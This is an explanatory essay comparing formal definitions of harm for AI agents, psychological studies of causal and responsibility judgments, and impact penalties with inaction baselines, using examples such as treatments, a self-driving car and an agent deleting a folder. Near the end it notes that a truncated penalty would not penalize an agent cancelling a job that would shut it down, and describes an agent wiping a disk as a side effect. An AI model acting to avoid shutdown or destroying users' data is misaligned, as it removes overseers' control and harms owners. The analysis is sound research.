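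Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is, and cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough. This assistant treats losses from the market like losses from its own actions. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade once its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12.

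### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in *Counterfactual harm* is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

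The harm calculation assumes that three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient dies after treatment 1 only if she is resistant and not robust, so she would have died without treatment too. A patient dies after treatment 2 if she is allergic, and half of allergic patients are robust. The probability that treatment 2 kills someone who would have lived untreated is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

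| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Patients who live but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires. Treatment 1 is the better choice for any positive λ.

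The same method gives less obvious results for a real drug. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

An extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would avoid this problem for these two treatments. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective calculated only from the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour needless harm in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. The result also applies to rewards learned from people's feedback.

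Their approach requires the agent to know things that no experiment can show directly. A trial can establish that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of patients on treatment 2 survive, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If all the allergic patients were robust, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients, and if none were, it would harm nobody. The 10% figure assumes that the traits are independent. A related problem, proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), is that an observer cannot infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be.

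### What counts as causing harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that the but-for test is the wrong place to start. They use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause, which Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. It is one of several competing definitions, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) cites a number of them. Their version is contrastive, meaning that it asks whether one act *rather than another* caused one outcome *rather than another*. Suppose X is the variable for the act, x is its actual value and x′ is an alternative. Then x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

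- AC1: The act x and the outcome o both happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change x to x′, the outcome becomes o′.
- AC3: No smaller part of the act satisfies the other two conditions.

AC1 requires that both the cause and the effect actually occurred. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. If dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match while wearing a hat is not a separate cause.

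AC2 is the main condition. If W, the set of variables held fixed, is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. Holding some variables fixed lets us set aside a backup that never took effect, such as a cannonball that hits a man just after he has died of a heart attack. The variables must be held at their actual values, so nobody can make an act into a cause by inventing facts.

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility, u, between 0 and 1, and add a default utility, d. This is the level of welfare that the person could normally expect, or that someone owed her. The act x harms her if H1 and H2 hold for some alternative x′, and strictly harms her if H3 holds for that alternative as well:

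- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: The act x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).
- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have followed x′ with no other variables held fixed.

H1 requires the person to end up below the default, which is meant to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit her, as when a man keeps golf clubs he might have given to a friend. H2 requires the act to have caused this outcome instead of a better one. Without H2, a surgeon who gave temporary relief to a patient with an incurable disease would count as harming her, because she would still be below normal health. H3 requires that the alternative would not actually have made her worse off.

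Suppose the owner's utility in case 1 of the folder example is 1 with the folder and 0 without it, and the default is 1. She ends up below the default, and she would have kept the folder if the agent had done nothing. The deletion therefore satisfies all three conditions and strictly harms her.

Checking every possible set W in a large model can take impractically long. Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to have only a few variables, each with a few values. Richens and colleagues reply that even their aripiprazole model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

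### The car that hits the fence

Harm and strict harm rarely differ, but they do in a self-driving car example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. The car detects a stationary car ahead on the highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over after an alert, which is too long. The software steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have.

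Let F be 1 if the car steers for the fence and 0 if it does nothing. The variables FH and CH represent whether the car hits the fence and whether it hits the stationary car. It hits the fence if it steers for it, and the stationary car otherwise. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1.

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we hold CH at 0, its actual value, because the car did not hit the stationary car, and we change F to 0. The car then hits nothing and Bob is uninjured. So steering for the fence, rather than doing nothing, caused a minor injury rather than no injury, and the software harmed Bob. But if we change F to 0 without holding anything fixed, the car hits the stationary car and Bob's utility is 0. H3 therefore fails, and the harm wasn't strict. The manufacturer can admit that its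 software harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse.

Bob uses a different model. He thinks the software could have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved around the stationary car without injury, so he gives F a third value, 2, for an alert. Changing F from 1 to 2, without holding anything fixed, raises his utility from 0.5 to 1, so H3 holds and the software strictly harmed him.

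Beckers and colleagues argue that the definition shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but they don't try to say who is right. The disagreement is partly about whether Bob could have reacted in time, which is a factual question, and partly about which alternatives the software should have had. The counterfactual harm formula gives the same two answers if we change the default action. Steering into the fence causes no harm compared with doing nothing, but if Bob is right about his driving, it causes a harm of 0.5 compared with alerting him.

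This flexibility is useful in a courtroom, where both sides can present their models. It is less useful for training an agent, because the manufacturer normally builds the model before any accident and can leave out the alternatives that would make its product look bad.

### Default action or default utility?

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the patient's original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the actual and default actions are identical. The formula then gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Using a default utility instead avoids this problem, because the patient's welfare can fall below the default even when the doctor did everything correctly.

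Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline for a particular question, and choosing it does not imply that it is harmless. To find out whether the medicine itself did harm, one should compare it with no treatment. They go through several such questions about their two treatments. The patient has died in each case below, and the last column gives the result of applying their formula to the three traits described earlier.

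| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as guidelines required | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as guidelines required | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

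The answers are sensible, but getting them requires knowing which default is appropriate. The doctor and the bystander both gave nothing, with the same result, so the difference between 0.6 and 0 comes entirely from the doctor's duty, which is not in the causal model.

A default utility has its own problems. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague who sees the theft gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he had at the start. If that amount is his default, H1 fails and the theft did not harm him, which seems wrong. But the basic version of their own formula gives the same result, because without the theft there would have been no gift, and Bob would have had the same amount.

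They handle this with path-specific harm, which counts an act's effects only along chosen routes through the causal model. Variables outside those routes keep their actual influence. If we leave out the route from the theft to the colleague's gift, Bob would have had both his own money and the gift without the theft, so the theft harmed him by the amount Alice took.

The difficulty is deciding which routes to leave out. In one example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before a better thief, Eve, would have stolen $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal model, in which Alice's act leads to a bad outcome and prevents a worse one. Intuitively, the theft harmed Bob and the shot didn't. Richens and colleagues get these answers by leaving out Alice's effect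 on Eve for the theft and including it for the shot. They justify including it by pointing out that Alice fired to prevent the torture. So her intention affects the result through the choice of routes, although the formula has no term for intention.

Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets the modeller tailor the results, and ask for a principled way of choosing paths. Richens and colleagues respond that medical researchers also have to choose a comparison treatment and which causal routes to include when they measure a drug's effect. This comparison is a fair defence of asking more than one question about harm. But an agent that subtracts λh from its utility needs a single number for harm, and someone must choose the routes before knowing which cases the agent will encounter.

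The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* doesn't leave the modeller to choose which variables to hold fixed, because any set that works satisfies AC2. Richens and colleagues argue that the definition therefore counts too much as harm. They describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. He would have died either way, but if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's decision counts as harming him.

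The 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* concedes a problem with a simpler example. Two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot someone, but one is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the victim dies whatever the officer decides. It seems right that the officer caused the death if he orders them to shoot, and far less plausible if he doesn't, yet the two cases have the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues say that norms about giving such orders could be used to distinguish the cases, but they set the issue aside because it affects theories of causation in general. The concession matters a great deal for matching human judgments, because it means that the equations alone do not determine the right answer.

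### How much harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they expanded in 2026, extend their definition to amounts. If x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The total harm is the largest value that any alternative gives. Because of the min, missing out on welfare above the default does not count as harm. For Bob, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. The manufacturer's model gives the same answer, because the quantitative version drops H3 on the grounds that it rarely matters. The measure therefore omits the distinction the manufacturer would have relied on in its defence.

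With a cure as the default, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients by this method and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% in *Counterfactual harm*. The 20% are all the patients who die after treatment 2, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The 16% are those who die after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8. The other 4% who die after treatment 1 would also have died with treatment 2 or no treatment, so treatment 1 didn't harm them.

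Richens and colleagues find the 16% implausible. Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, and doctors would ordinarily call it less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. Beckers and colleagues respond that with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, and so do better than one that used treatment 2. This is true if the hospital only minimizes harm. But Richens and colleagues maximize U − λh, which is 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment, so their agent would choose no treatment over treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. The objection still has some force, because Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 in the aripiprazole example.

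A more recent objection comes from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They consider three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with hypothetical results ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients get 1, and 5/6 get 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get 2, and 1/2 get 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get 3, and 1/6 get 6 |

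At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and will cause more harm than benefit compared with no treatment.

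This is a good argument against counting how many people are worse off without considering by how much, but a weaker one against the formula of Richens and colleagues, which includes the size of each loss. It also depends on changing the default at every step. If the default stays the same, each treatment gets one score, and the scores can't form a circle. Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. Researchers can estimate this measure from ordinary trials, but it gives treatments 1 and 2 the same score, so it loses the distinction the example was supposed to capture.

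### Who supplies the default?

Both groups leave the default to whoever uses their definition. Beckers and colleagues say they have no general recipe for choosing it, and they think a definition should be able to represent disagreement about defaults. They imagine a patient who dies because an AI system overlooked an operable brain tumour. The family compares the system's result with what a human radiologist would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes the policy could have produced.

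The choice of default can also reverse a recommendation. In *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can keep a patient stable with medication or offer surgery that will probably cure him but might kill him. If the default is full health and the risk of death is small, surgery is less harmful. If the patient has been on the medication for years and his present condition is the default, only surgery does harm.

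Some philosophers think this dependence on a comparison is unavoidable. Alastair Norcross holds that we can sensibly say an act is worse for someone than a particular alternative, but not that it simply harms her. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary practice of saying that acts harm people against him. Richens and colleagues are close to Norcross, since they think the question "was this harmful?" has no general answer until someone specifies a baseline. If that is correct, people who say that an agent harmed them must be assuming a default of their own, and a formula will agree with them only if its designer chose the same one.

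Neither group has collected data on which defaults people use. Richens and colleagues cite a psychological finding that people are more likely to attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than to someone who causes it as a side effect, but they mostly test their formula against their own intuitions. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge in *Quantifying Harm* that they argued for their default "simply by showing that it accords well with intuition". They point to an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value settings even when the possible payments and their probabilities were the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the setting changed people's default, whereas Rigoli and colleagues think it changed how much people valued the money. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its participants were choosing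 between payments, not judging whether anyone had caused harm.

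## The view that people judge by difference made and by intention

The computer scientists who defined harm mostly checked their definitions against their own intuitions. Psychologists have instead shown people an event, asked who or what caused it, and then looked for a procedure that reproduces the answers. One well-developed proposal is that people compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, much as an impact penalty does. They also infer what the agent was trying to do, a step that impact penalties lack.

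### Imagining the scene without the cause

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, used clips of billiard balls. In a typical clip, ball A hits ball B, and ball B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, they propose, people imagine the scene without A and work out where B would have gone. The main quantity in their counterfactual simulation model is

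P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

Here C is the candidate cause, S is everything that actually happened, e is the actual outcome, and e′ is the outcome in the imagined scene. The formula gives the probability that the outcome would have been different without C. This is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

The probability reflects people's uncertainty about where ball B would have rolled. To imitate this uncertainty, the researchers simulate the scene without A many times, adding small random changes to B's direction. In an example from *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), B misses the gate in three out of four simulations, so the model assigns a 75% probability that A caused B to go through.

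The model fits people's answers closely. One group of participants judged whether B would have missed the gate without A, and another judged whether A caused B to go through. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether participants were responding only to how the balls collided. They used pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically but their surroundings differed. In one clip an obstacle would have stopped B anyway, and in the other the way to the gate was clear. Participants said that A had prevented B from going through when the way was clear, but not when the obstacle was there. Eye movements suggest that people compare what happened with what would have happened without A, even when they aren't asked to. Among participants who had to answer a causal question,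 about a quarter of rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% among those who only had to say where B ended up.

Older studies by the psychologist David Mandel provide evidence that causal and counterfactual judgments can differ. People asked how an outcome could have been undone named events that were necessary for it, while people asked about its causes named events that were sufficient. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people make more than one comparison and also care about *how* the outcome came about. The model tests this by changing the cause slightly and checking whether the details of the outcome change.

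Two clips with three balls separate these comparisons. In the first, A knocks B into a third ball, E, which goes through the gate. E would have gone in without B, because A would have hit it directly, but participants still gave B a fairly high rating. In the second, E is rolling toward the gate and A is about to knock it away, but B knocks A aside first. E would have missed without B, yet participants gave B a fairly low rating, apparently because B never affected how E moved. A but-for test on whether E goes in would instead count B as a cause in the second clip and not in the first. But the evidence on physical contact is mixed. In an experiment with toy trains that Gerstenberg and colleagues describe, people rated opening a gate for a moving train about as highly as pushing the train.

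### Forecasts and hindsight

An agent with an impact penalty has to predict an action's effects before taking it, whereas people who judge causation usually know what happened. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg found that knowing what happened makes a large difference to these judgments.

In the first experiment, a player had ten steps to reach a star by one of two paths, some of which had doors that opened and closed at random. One group of 50 people judged beforehand whether the player would win by a particular path. A second group watched the whole attempt, including what the doors on the other path did, and judged whether the player would have won by that other path. A third group judged whether the player had won or lost because of the choice of path. These causal ratings correlated at 0.96 with the second group's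 hindsight judgments and at only 0.21 with the first group's forecasts.

A simpler rule using only the outcome and the final position of the doors reached 0.90, so the experiment is better evidence against forecasts than against simple rules. Unlike participants, however, that rule could not distinguish a door that opened in time from one that opened too late.

A penalty based on an average forecast, as in Krakovna's sushi example, can therefore be an accurate forecast and still differ from how people judge the particular occasion. The counterfactual harm formula of Richens and colleagues uses the actual outcome, so it is closer to human judgment in this respect.

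### Working out what an agent was trying to do

Unlike billiard balls, people have intentions, which observers try to infer. The usual model of this inference is inverse planning, which starts with a person's actions and works out which goal would best explain them. An ordinary planning program does the reverse, starting with a goal and finding the actions that serve it.

In their study of a blue figure that moves boxes to help or hinder a red one on its way to a star, Wu and colleagues give blue a reward of

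χ · (red's reward) − (cost of blue's actions)

If χ is 1, blue gains when red does well, and so tries to help. If χ is −1, blue tries to hinder. A program calculates how good each action would be for a helper and for a hinderer, and assumes that blue usually chooses the better actions. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(goal | actions) ∝ p(actions | goal) · p(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a hinderer would push a box into red's path 80% of the time, and a helper would do so 10% of the time. If an observer starts by thinking the two goals are equally likely and then sees blue push the box, the observer's probability that blue is a hinderer rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

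The last step combines the two parts into a predicted responsibility rating:

R = w₀ + w₁ · I + w₂ · C

The variable I is how sure people are that blue intended the actual result, and C is how sure they are that the result would have been different without blue. Both run from 0 to 100. If red failed, I is 100 when people are certain that blue was hindering, and if red succeeded, I is 100 when they are certain that blue was helping. A regression finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that best fit the ratings.

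### The closest direct test

In the first experiment, 200 participants each watched 30 clips. Fifty people answered each of the four questions, which were about intention, the counterfactual, effort and responsibility. The clips varied in blue's intention, whether red succeeded, and whether red would have succeeded alone.

Some comparisons show how difference made and intention each affect judgments. In two clips that Gerstenberg describes, red and blue make exactly the same moves, and red reaches the star in both. In one, a gap in the wall would have let red through anyway, and participants held blue much less responsible for red's success. In another clip, blue tries to obstruct red, but a box is already blocking the way. Participants still held blue responsible, even though red would have failed regardless.

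The second experiment used 24 clips and 150 new participants, and dropped the question about effort. Red could now guess what blue intended and, for example, wait for blue to move a box. Blue could take advantage of this by pretending to help. The table gives the correlation of each set of predictors with the average responsibility ratings, and the typical error in points.

| Predictors | Experiment 1: correlation (error) | Experiment 2: correlation (error) |
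|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 (11.8) | 0.92 (10.6) |
| Intention only | 0.90 (14.4) | 0.83 (14.9) |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 (23.6) | 0.86 (13.6) |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 (21.8) | not tested |
| Outcome and numbers of moves | 0.65 (24.6) | 0.50 (23.4) |

Combining the counterfactual with intention gave the best fit in each experiment. Effort was a poor substitute for intention, because a figure can work just as hard to obstruct someone as to help. The counterfactual alone accounted for 46% of the variation in judgments (the squared correlation) in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

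These fits used the answers of the other groups of participants, not the computer model's output, so they test whether people's views about intention and difference-making predict their views about responsibility. The computer model also reproduced the two sets of answers fairly well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, although Wu and colleagues had tuned some of its settings to those answers.

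The weights changed a lot between experiments. Intention mattered more than difference made in the first (w₁ = 0.69, w₂ = 0.25) but less in the second (w₁ = 0.38, w₂ = 0.55). The following table shows the fitted equations' predictions of blue's responsibility when red fails.

| Blue's part in red's failure | Experiment 1 weights | Experiment 2 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to hinder and made the difference | 97 | 98 |
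| Meant to hinder but made no difference | 72 | 43 |
| Meant to help but made the difference | 28 | 60 |

The two equations agree only about obstruction that is both deliberate and effective, so a designer who wanted to add intention to an impact penalty could not simply copy the weights from one of these experiments.

People also differed in which model best fitted their ratings. The full model fitted best for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but for only 14 of 50 in the second. In the second experiment, the counterfactual alone fitted best for about 20 people, and intention alone for about 15. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second set of clips was harder to interpret, which left people more room to choose what to rely on. In support, they found that answers about intention and about what would have happened were closer to the middle of the scale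 for these clips.

### Hindering without moving anything

One clip in the second experiment is a problem for any measure based only on objects. Blue walks up to a box and picks it up, as if to clear the way, but then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue harmed red by changing what red believed, but the box is exactly where it would have been without blue, so comparing box positions shows no impact.

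An impact measure can detect this if it also tracks red and simulates how red reacts, but that brings back the problem of clinginess. Participants had less trouble telling deception from help. They recognized blue's real intention, and some commented on how craftily blue had lured red into expecting help.

The clip also shows the difference between two easily confused baselines. Participants imagined blue being absent, whereas an inaction baseline leaves the agent in place, doing nothing. The difference hardly matters in the first experiment, because the figures can pass through each other and red ignores blue. But if red might wait for help, blue could delay red just by standing there.

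### What red should have learned

The third experiment asked about red's responsibility as well as blue's. The two figures met twice in the same place, and red always failed the second time. In helping trials, blue cleared the way in both rounds, but red took a different route in the second. In hindering trials, blue blocked red in the same way both times. Fifty people saw both rounds, another fifty saw only the second, and all of them rated the second.

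| Average responsibility rating | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the second round | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| Saw both rounds | 49.9 | 72.7 |
| Helping trials | 29.5 | 75.7 |
| Hindering trials | 79.7 | 42.0 |

People who had seen the first round held red much more responsible, presumably because red ought to have learned from it. They also held blue about 10 points less responsible, although blue did the same thing in the round they were rating. To model the ratings of red, Wu and colleagues changed the counterfactual by keeping blue in the scene and asking whether red would have succeeded with different beliefs about blue. The results of this simulation correlated with the ratings at 0.79.

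An impact penalty on blue would not be reduced just because red should have known better, and it shouldn't be if its purpose is to stop blue from getting in red's way. But the result means that a person's rating of one agent can depend on another agent's conduct, even when the physical events are the same.

### What the clips leave out

Wu and colleagues note that they studied hindering, which means obstructing someone's progress, rather than harming, which means causing injury or damage. They think counterfactual comparisons matter for both, but a red figure that misses a star loses much less than someone who loses the only copy of a folder.

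The main ratings were also of responsibility, which people may connect with intention more readily than they do causation. The earlier study by Wu and colleagues partly addresses this concern. In its second experiment, 50 people rated how far they agreed that red had succeeded or failed "because of" blue. A simulation in which blue did nothing, as in an inaction baseline, correlated with their answers at 0.84. Adding intention raised the correlation to 0.96 and cut the typical error from 25.6 points to 9.5. So intention seems to affect causal ratings too, unless participants took "because of" as a question about blame, a possibility the researchers raise.

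The later study provides little evidence about accidents, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in side effects. By design, in its first two experiments, whenever blue clearly changed the result, blue also intended that result. No type of clip showed a well-meaning blue turning a success into a failure, so the last row of predictions above is an extrapolation. This overlap probably also helped intention alone predict judgments so well in the first experiment, since blue was more likely to have made a difference when it meant to hinder. The earlier study did include one apparent accident, in which blue seemed to be helping but forced red to take a longer route. Participants were unsure what blue had intended and whether red would have succeeded otherwise.

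Blue also has no task of its own. It exists to help or hinder red, and participants had to confirm that they understood it could do either. An agent that breaks a vase while taking a shortcut across a room has another goal and isn't trying to help or hinder the vase's owner. The midpoint of the intention scale meant "unsure", not that the agent was indifferent.

### When nobody wants the bad outcome

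A driving experiment comes closer to the accidental case because both agents want the same thing. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared control of a car and arrived too late. Only the human knew about road closures, and only the AI knew about current traffic. At some point the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way.

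The commutes came in pairs with the same route, decisions and delay, but in one commute of each pair, choosing the other driver would have got the car there on time. This raised the human's responsibility rating by an average of 6.5 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect may have been close to zero.

Tsirtsis and colleagues predicted the human's responsibility with

r = a₁ + a₂ · E + a₃ · S + a₄ · E · S

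S is the probability that the other choice would have led to success. E is how strongly we would have expected the human to make that choice, given what she believed at the time. For example, E is high if she let the AI drive although she knew its route was probably closed. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with people's average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a rule based only on how long she drove.

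Most of this success came from E. A version with E alone did almost as well in cross-validation, which tests a model on answers not used to fit it. S alone did worst of the six versions. So when nobody intended the failure, people paid more attention to whether the human's decision was sensible than to whether a different one would have worked. But E can't be calculated from a driver's path alone, because it depends on her beliefs, and drivers with different beliefs can take the same path.

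How much each agent had done also mattered. For the AI, time at the wheel correlated with the ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the counterfactual model, although the AI's ratings varied little between commutes. Even for the human, time at the wheel was the best single explanation of the ratings given by 21 of the 50 participants. This suggests that in a complicated case many people look at who was driving instead of simulating alternatives.

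### A formula that works without intentions

There is also evidence that a formula can match people's ratings with no information about intention. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a formula called ResQu, short for responsibility quantification. It measures a person's share in a decision made with the help of an automated system:

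Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the system's advice. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the choice is, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the advice. Responsibility is 0 if the person always follows the advice, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the choice has no connection with the advice.

The task was a simulated factory inspection. Students saw rectangles of different heights and had to accept or reject each one, knowing that defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed the system's classification. Douer and Meyer varied how well the students and the systems could tell good items from bad ones. In a second experiment, they also tested an over-cautious system that was accurate but showed red for 80% of items so that it would miss almost no defects. The first experiment had 60 students and the second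 had 30.

| Student's ability | System | Formula | Share measured from choices | Students' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | Accurate but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| Low | Accurate (repeated) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |

The formula's values assume that students make the best possible use of the advice. Across the six conditions, these values correlated at 0.98 with the shares measured from the students' actual choices, and those shares correlated at 0.94 with the students' ratings of themselves. Douer and Meyer don't give a direct correlation between the formula and the ratings, but their averages imply one of about 0.98. The main discrepancy was that less able students with an accurate system relied on their own judgment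 far more than they should have.

This matches the best fit in the gridworld experiments, a correlation of 0.98 for blue's responsibility in the third experiment, but the ratings here were much easier for a formula to predict. The only bad outcomes were lost points, there was no victim, and no one could have wanted to let a defective item through. The rating came from statements such as "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action", which are more about reliance than guilt. When everyone's intentions are the same, a formula that leaves them out fits just as well. ResQu is therefore good evidence that people can judge their own contribution to a decision, but weak evidence that they would ignore intention when judging harm.

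### What a comparison of states cannot distinguish

An impact penalty with an inaction baseline includes a version of C, the difference an agent made, but no version of I, the agent's intention. In case 1 of the folder example, one agent might delete the folder because that is the quickest way to free space, and another because it wants to ruin the owner's work. The states before and after are the same for both agents, so with one auxiliary goal and the usual λ, each loses 0.67. The gridworld results suggest that people would hold the second agent more responsible.

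The evidence that people use to infer intention is available to the designer. Inverse planning requires only the sequence of states and actions, together with assumptions about what different goals would lead an agent to do. A penalty that compares two states, or two simulated futures, uses little of that sequence. A designer could keep the sequence and add a term for intention, but would then have to decide how to treat agents that are neither helping nor hindering. The driving experiment suggests that people would want to know what such an agent believed, and whether its choice was reasonable given those beliefs.

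Adding intention would not necessarily make the penalty better at limiting side effects. If ratings follow the fitted equations, people will be harsher than the penalty on an agent that tries to do damage but changes nothing, and more lenient on one that does damage unintentionally. Most side effects are unintended. An agent that wipes a disk to clear some logs doesn't mean to harm the owner of a folder on that disk, but the owner still loses the folder.

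## Omissions: harm the agent could have prevented

An owner can also lose a folder because an agent does nothing. In case 2 of the folder example, the agent sees that a scheduled job will delete the only copy, and it doesn't cancel the job. Suppose cancelling takes one command and is certain to work. Penalties that use inaction as the baseline score this omission zero, while the definitions of harm score it zero or one, depending on the default. People mostly rate similar omissions somewhere between zero and one.

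### Why doing nothing costs nothing

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty for case 2 is zero, whatever the folder contains. The agent's action a is ∅, so each term |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| of the attainable utility penalty is zero, and relative reachability compares a state with itself. Inaction rollouts don't change this, because they simulate the same future twice. The ordinary inaction baseline also gives zero if the agent has been idle from the start. An agent that spends the step on its own task may incur a penalty for something else, but the folder disappears in both futures and so adds nothing.

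The starting-state baseline does count the loss, but it gives the agent as much reason to stop a routine clean-up as a disastrous one. This is the same interference problem as in the sushi restaurant example.

### A penalty for the rescue

In case 5 the agent cancels the job and the folder survives. Suppose the job would have run n steps later, and the only auxiliary goal is again opening the folder. The two rollouts are the same until step n. From then on, the folder exists in one and not in the other, so the absolute difference is 1 at every step. If we add up these differences over time, as Krakovna and colleagues do, and give the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ so that all the weights sum to 1, the result is

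(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a job due at the next step, the penalty for the rescue is 0.99. The same calculation gives a penalty of 1 for deleting the folder, as in case 1. The agent therefore receives almost the same penalty for saving the folder at the last moment as for deleting it. For a rescue 100 steps in advance, the penalty is about 0.37.

A truncated difference drops the absolute value and counts only losses. It gives max(0 − 1, 0) = 0 at every step, so the agent is not penalized for the rescue. But the agent is also not penalized for cancelling a job that would shut it down, because this, like cancelling a job that would delete a folder, leaves the agent able to do more than if it had done nothing.

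The truncated version also gives the agent no reason to save the folder. Cancelling the job and ignoring it both score zero, so even a small reward for finishing the main task quickly makes the agent ignore the job.

People seem to judge helpful acts quite differently from harmful ones. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov asked participants to evaluate choices with known outcomes. When the outcome was the worse one, participants always thought worse of acts than of omissions. When it was the better one, this difference shrank or reversed. The absolute-difference measure lacks this asymmetry because it penalizes a large gain as heavily as a large loss.

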